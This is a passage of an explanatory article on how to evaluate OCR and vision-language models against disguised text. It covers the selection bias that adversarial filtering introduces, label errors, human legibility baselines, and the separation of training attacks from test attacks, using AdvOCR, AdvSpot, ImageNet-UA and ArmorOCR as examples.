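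This is regression to the mean, and it affects any set selected by a noisy measurement. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a set of problems selected for medium difficulty using eight attempts each. The model solved them 52.2% of the time in those attempts and 55.2% of the time in a new measurement with 128 attempts. The shift is small partly because eight attempts give a much less noisy measurement than one. An evaluator who filters on several runs will keep fewer images that the model failed by chance, so that model's score will rise less on a retest.

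The same arithmetic shows why AdvOCR's wording matters. Add a Model C that also reads 80% of the images and errs independently of the others. If an image is kept only when both A and C fail, 40 images remain and both models score 0%. If an image is kept when either fails, 360 remain, and A and C each read 160 of them, or 44%. Model B scores 80% either way. A reader who does not know which rule the evaluator used cannot tell how much the selection disadvantaged the filtering models.

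### Do AdvOCR's scores show the bias?

Xu and colleagues tested the two filtering models and 17 others, not counting the system they trained themselves. The table gives results for the filtering models, some related models and three other strong models. For the last column, the models were set to answer more randomly, and a question counts as correct if any of five attempts succeeded.

| Model | Used as a filter | Real-world half | Synthetic half | Overall | Overall, five attempts |
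|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 12% | 22% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 10% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| o3 | No | 14% | 16% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 18% | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 24% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 20% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 22% | 8% | 15% | 26% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | No | 22% | 12% | 17% | 30% |
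| Qwen3-VL-plus | No | 38% | 10% | 24% | 29% |

The filtering models scored 17% and 15% overall, and the median of the other 17 models was 15%, so there is no sign of an 80-point gap. But GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were strong models that one would expect to beat the median comfortably, so comparing them with other models from their own families is more informative.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better than both smaller versions on the synthetic images, but no better than the 3B version on the real-world images, despite having about 24 times as many parameters. Filtering would produce this pattern, because Xu and colleagues seem to have added the synthetic images after filtering. However, the pattern rests on very few answers. Each half has 50 questions, and on the synthetic half the 72B version got only five right, while the smaller versions got two and three.

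GPT-5 scored below the older GPT-4.1 on both halves, which fits with the questions being designed to mislead GPT-5. But GPT models may also just be weak on this kind of text. When Cao and colleagues tested nine models on AdvOCR, GPT-5.1 came last with 20%. Questions designed to mislead GPT-5 could also mislead GPT-5.1, since the two models are closely related. But GPT-5.1 also came last of the same nine on AdvSpot, and Cao and colleagues don't mention filtering by a GPT model when they describe how they built it. Language may matter too, since Xu and colleagues attribute the strong results of the Qwen and Doubao models to their optimization for Chinese.

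The repeated attempts do not settle the matter either. GPT-5 gained four points from them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained nothing, and Doubao gained 13. If chance had put many images into the set, the filtering models should have gained more. Their scores on the real-world half are also consistent with either filtering rule. Under the looser rule, each model could have read some of the images from the start. Under the stricter one, the models could have succeeded later through luck, or because answering a question about an image is a different task from the filtering task.

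The scores suggest that most of the difficulty is shared across models. Apart from their own system, the models that Cao and colleagues tested on AdvOCR scored between 20% and 38%, although none had been used to filter the images. If their errors had been independent of the filtering models' errors, they should have scored about as well on AdvOCR as on the images the filter removed. AdvOCR is probably a hard test for general models, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares with any of the others.

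### The debate over adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering means using a model to remove the easy examples from a collection. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used it to build ImageNet-A, an early example with images, from unaltered photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a popular image classifier, and deleted every photograph that either version classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which it gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, and the filter left 8,925. They then limited how often each type of mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of those by hand.

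A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with the 90% or more that classifiers usually reach on ordinary photographs of the same objects. DenseNet-121, a different design that had no part in the filtering, also scored around 2%, which supports the conclusion in "Natural Adversarial Examples" that image classifiers share many weaknesses. The best result the paper describes was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a model that works quite differently from ResNet-50. Some of that lead presumably reflects better vision, and some may arise because the photographs weren't selected to defeat a model like DeiT-base, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

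Phang and colleagues tested the fairness question on four English-language benchmarks. Their filter, AFLite, takes one model's internal representation of each example, trains many simple classifiers on those representations, and discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered with each of 18 models in turn and ran all 18 on each filtered set. Filtering with stronger models made the sets harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

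Almost every model fell several places in the rankings on the set it had filtered itself, and none rose. Even without those cases, the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that all the models are close to guessing and chance decides their order. Either way, a ranking that depends on the filter is a poor guide for a buyer choosing an OCR system.

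They also found that stronger filters kept more of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. OCR has a similar problem with wrong transcriptions, because a model that reads the image correctly is scored as wrong, which makes the image look hard. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have wrong transcriptions and the filter keeps 200 images, all 20 will normally be among them. The share of wrong transcriptions then rises from 2% to 10%, so people have to check the images that the filter keeps.

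More recent benchmark builders accept some of this criticism. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. They acknowledge that it may not be possible to compare those two models fairly with others, and they leave both out of their main results table. They also describe a subtler bias. One task asked for the truth value of long logical expressions, and lengthening the expressions did not make it harder for the Gemini model, which solved them with Python code. The team replaced some of the terms with ordinary sentences to prevent this. If the model had not used code, they might have stopped earlier and left the task easy for any model that did.

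Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the best defense of filtering in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a set of text questions about everyday life in Taiwan. From 2,665 questions, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To measure the bias from this selection, they repeated it with one model left out, then tested that model on the questions selected. Models of middling ability scored within three points of the average for the models used in the selection. Only two models, less than a point apart on the full set, swapped places in the ranking.

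Their figures also show that a model scores lower when it is used to select the questions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on the 1,505 questions selected using the other models. Including it in the selection added 191 questions that it alone had got wrong, and its score fell to 46.9%. The score of Mistral-Large, the strongest model in the group, fell by less than one percentage point.

These penalties are small because the filter was mild. It kept 64% of the questions, and a failure by any one of seven models was enough to keep a question. AdvOCR's filter used only two models and kept about 16% of its images. Huang and colleagues' results therefore show that filtering can be nearly fair, but not that a filter as severe as AdvOCR's is.

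### Reducing the bias

An evaluator can filter with several models from different families and leave all of them out of the ranking. Using several makes the set less dependent on one model's quirks, and leaving them out avoids the unfair comparison. Results for models closely related to the filters need at least a warning, as the newly trained ResNet-50 shows. Models that people want to compare should not be used as filters if older or less important ones will do. If a filtering model has to appear in the results, the evaluator can score it on the images that the other filters selected, as Huang and colleagues did, though each such model is then tested on a slightly different set of images.

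Evaluators can compare model families to check whether models related to the filtering models are at a disadvantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares the families that helped to filter its questions with those that did not. The filtering families included some of the strongest models in the test, so a difference between the groups could reflect ability as easily as bias. Comparing a filtering model with others in its own family, as in the table above, partly avoids this problem.

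The evaluator should also set aside a random sample of the candidates before any model has seen them, and test every system on it. In the example with Models A and B, each would read about 160 of 200 randomly chosen images, which would expose the 80-point gap as a product of the filter. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives a more general reason. If a test's mix of easy and hard questions differs from the mix that matters in use, it can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. A model can also improve a great deal on questions of medium difficulty without its score moving, if the test has few of them. A developer who fixes most failures on lightly disguised text deserves to see that progress, and a set made up only of the hardest images may hide it. (Even the random sample describes only the candidates. It does not show how often such images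 turn up in ordinary use.)

Finally, the evaluator should publish how many images each step removed, along with the exact rule, the versions and settings of the filtering models, the number of runs and the date. ImageNet-A's dragonfly figures are a good example. AdvSpot reports no counts between its "tens of thousands" of candidates and its 383 images, and AdvOCR does not report how many of its roughly 200 surviving images reached the final set. The date matters because test sets become less difficult over time. Huang and colleagues chose their questions in August 2026 so that the filtering models would score between about 47% and 75%. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models they had tested scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

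## Checking that people can still read the images

Selecting for difficulty also picks up images that nobody can read, and a model's score alone does not show which ones they are. On the full-size overlaid texts made by İncidelen and colleagues, none of the six models read more than 1% of the softly shaded texts correctly, while people read 96.3% of them. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, neither the models nor the people could read any of the sharply outlined texts. The model scores are almost identical, so an evaluator needs a human baseline (the score people get on the same images) to see that only the first result is evidence of a gap between people and machines.

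### Three faults in a test image

Besides illegible images, a test set can contain ambiguous transcriptions, where people can read the image but could reasonably write down more than one answer, and wrong labels, where the recorded answer does not match readable text. *What Is Wrong with Synthetic Data for Scene Text Recognition?* (2026) includes examples close to all three among its best recognizer's errors. Blur made one word nearly illegible even to human annotators, and an artistic font made G and C easy to confuse. In a third image, the text was "ASSGO" but the label was "ASSGC", so the model's correct answer counted as an error.

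Illegible images lower every model's score, which makes the attack look stronger than it is and narrows the gaps between models. They can also reward guessing, because a model that fills in a likely word will sometimes be right, while one that marks the text as unreadable, the best answer available, scores zero. Ambiguous transcriptions affect models unevenly. If an image contains two texts and the answer key lists only one, a model can lose the point by transcribing the other.

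A wrong label penalizes a correct reading and rewards a model that repeats the mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned pages that models sort by document type, and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test pages have the same error rate, a model that always chose the right category would score about 89.5%, and a model could score 98.8% only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

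Suppose that a hard set of 200 images contains 20 illegible ones and another 10 with wrong labels. Leaving aside lucky guesses, a perfect reader would score 85%. A model that scores 68% has read 136 of the 170 legible, correctly labeled images, or 80%. Anyone who assumes that the highest possible score is 100% will put the model's failure rate on those 170 images at 32% instead of 20%.

These faults are common among the images that models miss. In *Revisiting Scene Text Recognition*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 13 recognizers on 7,672 images of text in everyday scenes and found 298 that none of them could read. Of these, 25.5% had wrong labels, and people could barely read another 35.2%. The remaining 117 images (39%) were clearly recognizer errors. Outside OCR, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. About 11% of all its validation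 labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that all 66 classifiers in the study missed.

Human checks during construction do not catch every error. OCRBench v2 has 10,000 question-answer pairs that its makers describe as human-verified. *PolyOCR-Venus* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark, corrected 626 inaccurate or incomplete answers, and rewrote 584 questions with ambiguous instructions. It also listed every acceptable answer when a question had more than one, which is the simplest remedy for an ambiguous transcription.

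Model errors can show where to look for wrong labels. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranks handwriting samples by a model's CER and has people review the worst. In two of the cleaner datasets, reviewers had to check less than 5% and less than 2% of the test samples. This saves little work on an adversarial set, where most images have a high CER. If each image has a plain version with the same text, the evaluator can rank the plain versions instead.

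### How AdvSpot's makers checked its images

For AdvSpot, published in August 2026, Cao and colleagues narrowed tens of thousands of candidates to the text regions on which two independent annotators agreed. Each annotator drew a box around the text, typed it out and chose a type of disguise.

A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then drafted a question about each region, using the image, the box and the transcription. The question had to identify the region without revealing the text. Experts reviewed every question and answer twice, correcting errors and checking that the question pointed to only one region and that the answer matched the transcription. This process produced 389 questions about 383 images.

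This procedure protects well against wrong labels and ambiguous questions, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. It also shows that a careful person can recover the text. It is much weaker evidence that someone who sees the image only for a moment could read it. The annotators knew there might be hidden text and were looking for it. The reviewers worked with the transcription, and a word in a pattern of dots is much easier to see once you know what it is.

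Agreement between the two annotators also doesn't measure how accurately people can read the images. The team removed the regions on which they disagreed, so those two people would score close to 100% on the rest. A new reader might score 95% or 70%.

How quickly people must be able to read an image depends on the threat model. If two people have agreed to exchange messages in dot patterns, they will take the time to decode them, so careful reading is the right standard. If someone posts a banned slogan for strangers scrolling past, the attack fails unless people can read it quickly.

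### What matched pairs rule out

For a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues made 100 matched pairs for each of five disguises. Each pair has the same text and layout in plain and disguised form. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's full results. Box overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Disguise | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, disguised | Box overlap, plain | Box overlap, disguised |
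|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored text | 99% | 2% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Pattern laid over the text | 100% | 74% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Letters made of dots | 100% | 2% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| Letters made of lines | 99% | 27% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| Text merged into an AI-generated scene | 99% | 24% | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| All five | 99.4% | 25.8% | 92.1% | 74.4% |

The model answered correctly on 497 of the 500 plain images, so difficult words, long strings and awkward layouts cannot explain why it failed on most of the disguised ones. Wrong labels cannot explain it either, because the two images in a pair share an answer, and a wrong label would normally make the model fail on the plain image too. The model's box overlap shows that it did not overlook the mirrored text.

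The design cannot rule out that a disguise made some of the text illegible. Most people can read a mirrored word with a little effort, but it is harder to be sure that they can read letters merged into a generated landscape. A model's score would fall in the same way whether or not people could read the text. For a different test of 400 images, Cao and colleagues had people verify that each image was readable. This is a useful safeguard, but a yes-or-no check does not produce a human error rate to compare with the model's. The surest way to find out how well people can read the disguised text is to have them read the same pairs.

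### What studies of human readers have found

People are good at reading damaged text, but how well they read it depends on how it was altered. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking characters and reported that people reliably recovered the text, while language software sometimes failed badly. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) later found in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that one version of this attack made words very hard to read when it changed many of the letters. The software's failures on those words are therefore weak evidence that people read altered text better than software does.

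To find out when altered words become unreadable, Seth and colleagues built a dataset called LEGIT from 7,600 common English words. They replaced letters with look-alikes from more than 100 scripts and showed annotators two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original. The annotators chose the more legible version, or answered that both or neither were legible. The study used 150 annotators and excluded 686 others who failed the first quality check. Three people judged each pair in the test portion. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6%. Annotators usually took 30 to 45 seconds for a batch of 20 pairs, or about two seconds per pair, so these judgments are much closer to reading at a glance than AdvSpot's annotations are.

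However, the annotators rated the words without typing them out, and people can find a word legible and still misread it. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to look like "ban", which a rater who has not seen the original will call legible. They left out words of fewer than four letters to make such cases rarer. The same problem would arise in OCR if an attacker redrew "hire" until people read it as "fire". Raters would approve the image, and the evaluator would then mark a model wrong for answering "fire", even though people would give the same answer.

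Asking people to transcribe the text avoids this. *Visible Yet Unreadable* tested 10 native readers on 100 Chinese idioms with cut and recombined characters, and on 100 English words with one half printed over the other in a different color. It reports that the readers scored 100% on both tasks, while no model exceeded 5.2% on whole idioms or about 20% on the English words. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the human score may be slightly too high, since the paper also describes the readers as near-perfect. The idioms are fixed four-character phrases, so a reader who makes out two characters can often supply the others.

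İncidelen and colleagues also had 10 people type what they saw, with two people reading each image. They asked participants to write each text on its own line and not to guess. They set no limit on time or viewing distance, so participants could step back or squint, which blurs the sharp outlines much as shrinking the image does. The models had no such help with the full-size images. Participants also saw the images at both sizes, so anyone who saw the small version first would already have known the shaded text when viewing the large one.

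In *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (2021), 20 manuscript experts judged how much of the text in each image was readable. Some pointed out that the result ignored the time and effort of reading. They also noted that to decipher an image, experts normally adjust its contrast, brightness and scale, which the study did not allow. A human baseline therefore depends on how long people can look at an image and how they can adjust it.

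### Automatic substitutes for human readers

Reading tests take time, so many attack studies limit pixel changes instead. Sun and colleagues assume that a page altered within their limit looks unchanged to a human reader. For black print on white paper, a limit of 8/255 does at least keep the text legible. The ink can become 8 levels lighter and the paper 8 levels darker, which leaves 239 of the original 255 levels of contrast. But the same limit could erase pale gray text that differs from its background by 16 levels or less. The limit also excludes mirrored text and most other alterations that people can still read.

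Similarity measures compare the altered image with the original. A popular one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images:

SSIM(x, y) = [ (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ]

Here x and y are matching windows, μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the page's score is the average over all windows.

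SSIM can be wrong in both directions. Swapping black and white makes the covariance negative, so windows that contain text score below zero, although people can easily read white text on black. Replacing one digit in an invoice total changes the amount but affects only a few windows, so the page still scores close to 1.

A large model can also judge legibility. Cao and colleagues used one to check ArmorOCR's training data, though not AdvSpot. Qwen3-VL-235B checked about 343,000 synthetic images and rejected those in which the disguise had destroyed the text, leaving 191,000. Some of the rejected images may have been readable to people and too hard only for the model. In training data, that mistake wastes some useful examples.

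Using the same method to filter a test set would be circular, because it would remove the images that people can read and models cannot. On AdvSpot, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 38.3% of the 389 questions correctly. Treating its failures as proof that the text is illegible would remove about 240 questions, even though two people had agreed on the text in each case, and the model would then score 100% on the rest.

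Showing the judge the correct answer creates the opposite problem, since it may then report text that nobody could read unaided. Letting it flip or shrink the image is more helpful. If it can then read the text, the text is recoverable, but people may not be able to read it in the original image.

Automatic measures of legibility work better when they are trained on human judgments. Seth and colleagues trained part of the recognizer TrOCR on their annotators' ratings and tested it against a simple pixel comparison. The trained model predicted which words people would find legible with an F1 score of 0.905 out of 1, against 0.845 for the pixel comparison. On words with more than 40% of their letters changed, the scores fell to 0.726 and 0.583. People had rated about 9% of the words that the trained model passed as illegible. The model also did worse on words that divided the annotators (0.85)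 than on words that all three judged alike (0.96). A model like this can filter out clearly illegible images, but people still need to check the borderline ones. It should also have a different design from the system under test, because otherwise both may fail on the same images.

### A protocol for the human baseline

Readers should have had no part in making, labeling or selecting the images. For matched pairs, each reader should see only one version of a text, plain or disguised. Readers should type what they read and leave a blank for anything they cannot read. They should get the same image and instructions as the model, and the evaluator should record whether they could zoom in or change the contrast.

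The time limit should fit the threat model. For a short text, testers can show the image for five seconds, record the reader's answer, then let the reader study the image without a time limit and answer again. The first score measures reading at a glance, and the second measures whether people can recover the text at all. A full page needs a longer limit, perhaps based on how long people take to read the plain version. For a set the size of AdvSpot, which has 389 questions, three people spending 20 seconds on each question would need only about six and a half hours in total.

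The pattern of answers also helps to identify the fault in a bad image:

| What the readers type | Likely fault | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The same text, but it differs from the label | Wrong label, or an alteration that changed the text itself | Check the original, then correct the label or drop the image |
| Two or more plausible readings | Ambiguous transcription | Accept each valid reading, or reword the question |
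| Blanks or unrelated guesses | Illegible image | Remove it from the main score and report how many were removed |

If the evaluator removes images that the readers failed on, they need new readers to measure the final baseline. Some of the first group will have read an image by luck, so their score on the remaining images will be too high. The same selection effect works in the opposite direction for a model used to filter the images, lowering its score.

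The report should give the human character error rate (CER) beside the model's, for both the plain and disguised images, scored with the same rules for capitals, spaces and punctuation. If people's CER rises from 1% on the plain images to 4% on the disguised ones, while a model's rises from 1% to 45%, the disguise has added 3 percentage points to the human rate and 44 to the model's, a difference of 41 points. If the human CER rises to 35% instead, the difference is only 10 points, and most of the model's errors might be due to the images being hard for anyone to read.

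## Separating the attacks used in training from those used in the test

An image that people can read but most models cannot may still be easy for a model trained on thousands of similar images. A high score then shows only that the training worked on that kind of image. To judge whether the score supports a claim about other kinds, the evaluator has to know how different the test attacks are from the training attacks.

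### Degrees of separation

The smallest separation is to test on new images from the same generator. Suppose a developer writes a program that forms letters out of dots of different sizes, trains a model on 10,000 of its images, and tests the model on another 1,000 made with the same settings. A good score shows that the model did more than memorize the training images, but it only supports a claim about new text drawn in the same way. Even this claim is doubtful if the two sets of images share too much. For example, if the program picks its words from a list of 500, the model can learn to guess a word from a few visible strokes. The test therefore needs words, fonts and backgrounds that the training images did not use.

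The developer can separate the two sets further by testing on new settings within the same family of attacks. For example, the training images might use dots that vary in size, and the test images dots that vary in density. A good score then supports the claim that the model can read letters made of dots, at least across the settings tested. The developer has to judge how different the settings should be, but a change from 10-pixel to 11-pixel dots is too small to count for much.

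The developer could also train on dots and test on mirrored text, which is a new family. Only this kind of test gives direct evidence of whether the system can read disguises it has never encountered. A single new family is weak evidence because the next one may be much harder, so the test should include several. The evaluator should also judge whether a family is new by how the disguise works, not by its name. Letters made of dots and letters made of tiny stars sound different, but a model that has learned to ignore fine detail will probably read both.

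Another team may also build the test set. It will make different choices about things the developer may not have noticed, such as the language of the text, the source of the images and the wording of the questions. A good score on that set is evidence that the result does not depend on one team's habits. But teams often copy the same well-known tricks, so the set can still contain familiar attacks. The evaluator should therefore record separately who built the set and which attack families it contains.

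### ImageNet-UA and its hidden attacks

In 2019, researchers defending image classifiers usually trained a model against one kind of attack and then tested it against the same kind. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks on ordinary photographs. Its rules forbid developers from using the test attacks when building a defense.

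The 2023 revision has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. One adds snowflakes to the picture, another warps it, and a third lays a pattern like wood grain over it. Each attack fixes the kind of change and then uses a PGD search to find a damaging version:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, A is the attack, and δ is the set of numbers that control the attack, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The attacker's search has full access to the finished model, but the developer does not know the attacks in advance.

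Eight of the attacks make up the main test, and the score, called UA2, is the average accuracy under them:

UA2 = (1/8) × sum over the eight attacks A of accuracy(A)

The other eleven are available for tuning. OCR evaluators could usefully copy this three-way division, because a developer who compares versions of a model on the test attacks and keeps the best one has used those attacks in development, even if no test image entered the training data.

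In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, training a classifier against one kind of attack gave it only a little protection against attacks absent from training. They compared a ResNet-50 classifier that had ordinary training with one trained against small changes to every pixel, the most common defense. Under the kind of attack used in its training, the defended classifier was 38.9% accurate, compared with 0% for the ordinary one. Under the eight test attacks, it was 10.0% accurate, compared with 1.6%. It was also less accurate on clean photographs, at 54.5% compared with 76.1%.

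Training against attacks that limit the overall change to the image (its ℓ2 norm) did somewhat better, with a UA2 of 13.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as a stronger baseline. However, the whole advantage comes from one attack, which perturbs the image in JPEG's compressed form. Against that attack, the ℓ2-trained model scored 39.7% and the other model 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively. An evaluator who reports only the overall average can make a defense against one test attack look like general robustness, so each attack family needs its own score.

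Some models and training methods transfer better to unforeseen attacks than others. DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabeled images, scored 27.7% on these attacks, the best result in the benchmark. On a benchmark of smaller images, adding random image alterations to adversarial training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. More varied training can help against attacks the developer did not foresee, but confirming that it has helped requires a test on such attacks.

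### What makes an attack unforeseen

The word "unforeseen" had no agreed definition until Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proposed one. They call the changes that the developer trains against the source threat model, S, and the changes that the real attacker can make the target threat model, T. The attacker is unforeseen if T includes everything in S and more. They then split the gap between training and deployment into two parts:

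L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ]

Here f is the model, and each L is its average error under the worst change allowed to each image. L̂_S is the error on the training images under the training attack, L_S is the error on new images under the same attack, and L_T is the error on new images under the wider threat model. Testing on new images from the developer's own generator measures the second bracket, L_S − L̂_S, but not the first, L_T − L_S, which can be far larger.

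In one experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a small classifier against limited pixel changes. It got 47.5% of new images right under that attack. When it also had to get each image right under larger pixel changes, warping and recoloring, accuracy fell to 2.5%. Recoloring alone left accuracy at 47.5%, while warping alone cut it to 4.4%, though neither was used in training. Knowing only that an attack was left out of training therefore tells us little about how hard the test is.

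Their remedy penalizes a model whose internal features vary a lot when the attacker changes an image. This raised accuracy under the combined attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.8% to 72.9%. The remedy is based on a theorem that bounds the first bracket in terms of how much the features vary across T. Developers do not know T, so they can only reduce the variation across S and hope that the variation across T falls too. Dai and colleagues prove that the two are linked for simple linear models and some pixel attacks, but say it is unclear whether they are linked for neural networks. There is no obvious reason to expect such a link between dot patterns and mirrored text.

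*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers developers who learn about new attacks over time and keep updating their models. It describes adversarial training as the existing defense that developers can most easily adjust to different attacks. When models are updated this way, an attack is new only to a particular version of a model. Once the developer has trained against it, it becomes a training attack, and evaluators need a different one to test the next version.

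### Where ArmorOCR improved

ArmorOCR is a useful example because Cao and colleagues report its results at several degrees of separation between the training and test attacks. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 120,000 synthetic images after removing those it could already read, so the training data concentrated on the base model's failures.

The first stage used 50,000 images and two copies of the model. The "student" received only the disguised image, while the "teacher" received the correct text, a description of the disguise, and a version of the image that the team had resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed to make the text easier to read. The student learned to match the teacher's predictions. The second stage used 70,000 images and rewarded the model for locating text, transcribing it and answering questions about it. The model's accuracy on AdvSpot rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after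 the first stage and to 57.1% after the second.

Most of the improvement came from five of AdvSpot's thirteen types: symbol encoding, dot encoding, line encoding, text blended into AI-generated scenes, and patterns laid over text. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of examples of each type, rose from 10.9% to 67.3% on these five and from 42.4% to 47.5% on the other eight.

ArmorOCR's net gain was 93 examples in the group of five types and 13 in the group of eight, and mirrored text accounts for 8 of those 13. The lower starting point does not explain the difference, because the base model missed 147 examples in each group and so had equal room to improve. The eight types are also not impossible to read, since Gemini 3.6 Flash got 66% of those examples right.

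The most likely explanation is that the model improved on the disguises it trained on. Cao and colleagues list exact training settings for four mechanisms: AI-blended text, dots, lines and overlaid patterns. They also mention ASCII art, which builds letters out of typed symbols, so each of the five types closely resembles a disguise in the training data. But they do not give a full list of the training disguises. One of their sample training prompts describes text rotated by about 8 degrees, so the training set included some rotated text too, yet accuracy on AdvSpot's rotated text rose by only 6 points. The split between the two groups therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model did not learn to handle families it had not seen.

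The teacher may also have been more useful for some types than for others. Shrinking an image can bring out letters hidden in dots or in a generated scene, but it does little for untidy handwriting or a badly exposed photograph. If so, most of the eight types might have improved little even if the training set had included many examples of them. Mirrored text fits this explanation well, because flipping the image completely restores the text, and mirrored text was the only type to gain more than 10 points. The published results are not enough to separate the effect of the training images from the effect of the method.

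### New settings in familiar families

To test transfer more directly, Cao and colleagues made 400 images, 100 in each of four families, using settings they had kept out of both training stages.

| Family | Settings in training | Settings in the test | Qwen3-VL-8B | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-blended text | One image-generating model | Two other image-generating models | 20% | 76% |
| Letters made of dots | Dot size | Dot density; dot color | 5% | 52% |
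| Letters made of lines | Line width | Line brightness; faint waves; shifted lines | 1% | 51% |
| Pattern laid over the text | Dots, stripes and curves | Crosshatching, checkerboards and dashed lines | 4% | 58% |
| All four | | | 7.5% | 59.3% |

This is strong evidence that ArmorOCR learned more than the exact appearance of its training images. A model that had only learned to read dots of different sizes would be unlikely to improve on dots of different densities. Cao and colleagues claim transfer only to "unseen configurations within known synthesis families".

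The experiment does not show how much the change of settings lowered accuracy, because no score is reported for fresh images made with the training settings. If ArmorOCR would have read 95% of those images, the drop was 36 points, but if it would have read 62%, the drop was only about 3. An evaluator can measure the drop by generating one batch of images with the training settings and another with the test settings, using the same words in both, and comparing the scores.

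Settings can also greatly change the difficulty of a family of attacks. In the matched pairs used to test Qwen3-VL-8B, the model read 74% of the texts with a pattern laid over them, but only 4% with the new patterns. Someone who ran only the first test could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the model was robust to pattern overlays.

### Test sets from other teams

Cao and colleagues also tested ArmorOCR on two sets they did not build, AdvOCR and SmuggleBench. The table lists these results with the earlier ones, ordered by size of gain.

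| Test | Built by | Base model | ArmorOCR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSpot, five types | ArmorOCR's developers | 10.9% | 67.3% | 56 |
| AdvOCR, synthetic half | Another team | 12% | 68% | 56 |
| New settings, four families | ArmorOCR's developers | 7.5% | 59.3% | 52 |
| AdvOCR, real-world half | Another team | 30% | 44% | 14 |
| AdvSpot, eight types | ArmorOCR's developers | 42.4% | 47.5% | 5 |
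| SmuggleBench | Another team | 13.3% | 17.1% | 4 |

SmuggleBench uses its own scoring measure, so its points are not directly comparable with the others. But in relative terms, its score rose by less than a third, while the score on AdvSpot nearly doubled.

Who built the set does not explain the pattern. Another team, Xu and colleagues, made the synthetic half of AdvOCR, yet the gain there was as large as on the best types in AdvSpot. They imitated tricks they had seen in real failures, and two teams that imitate popular tricks with software may well produce similar images. Each half of AdvOCR has 50 questions, but ArmorOCR answered only 7 more correctly than its base model on the real-world half, compared with 28 more on the synthetic half. The base model had missed 35 real-world questions and 44 synthetic ones, so the difference in room to improve is again too small to explain this.

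ArmorOCR became much better at the synthetic disguises in one half of AdvOCR and moderately better at the tricks collected from real use in the other. A developer who reported only the overall rise, from 21% to 56%, could truthfully say that an independent test had confirmed the improvement, but would leave out this difference.

### The case that ArmorOCR's gains are real

Cao and colleagues give several reasons to think that the improvement reflects better perception. One is that chance cannot explain it. When they resampled AdvSpot's images 10,000 times, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain was 22 to 33 points. The first stage of training also gave similar scores with five different random seeds, from 46.0% to 46.8%.

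Exposure to the synthetic images was not enough to produce the full gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50,000 images, with the correct text as the target, brought the base model to only 32.9%, and rewarding correct answers brought it to 37.3%, compared with 46.8% for the teacher-student method. The method also helped other models. InternVL3.5-8B went from 11.6% to 25.4% after both stages, and Qwen3.5-9B from 29.8% to 55.3%. ArmorOCR performed about as well as its base model on three general OCR benchmarks, so its improvement on disguised text did not make it worse at plain text.

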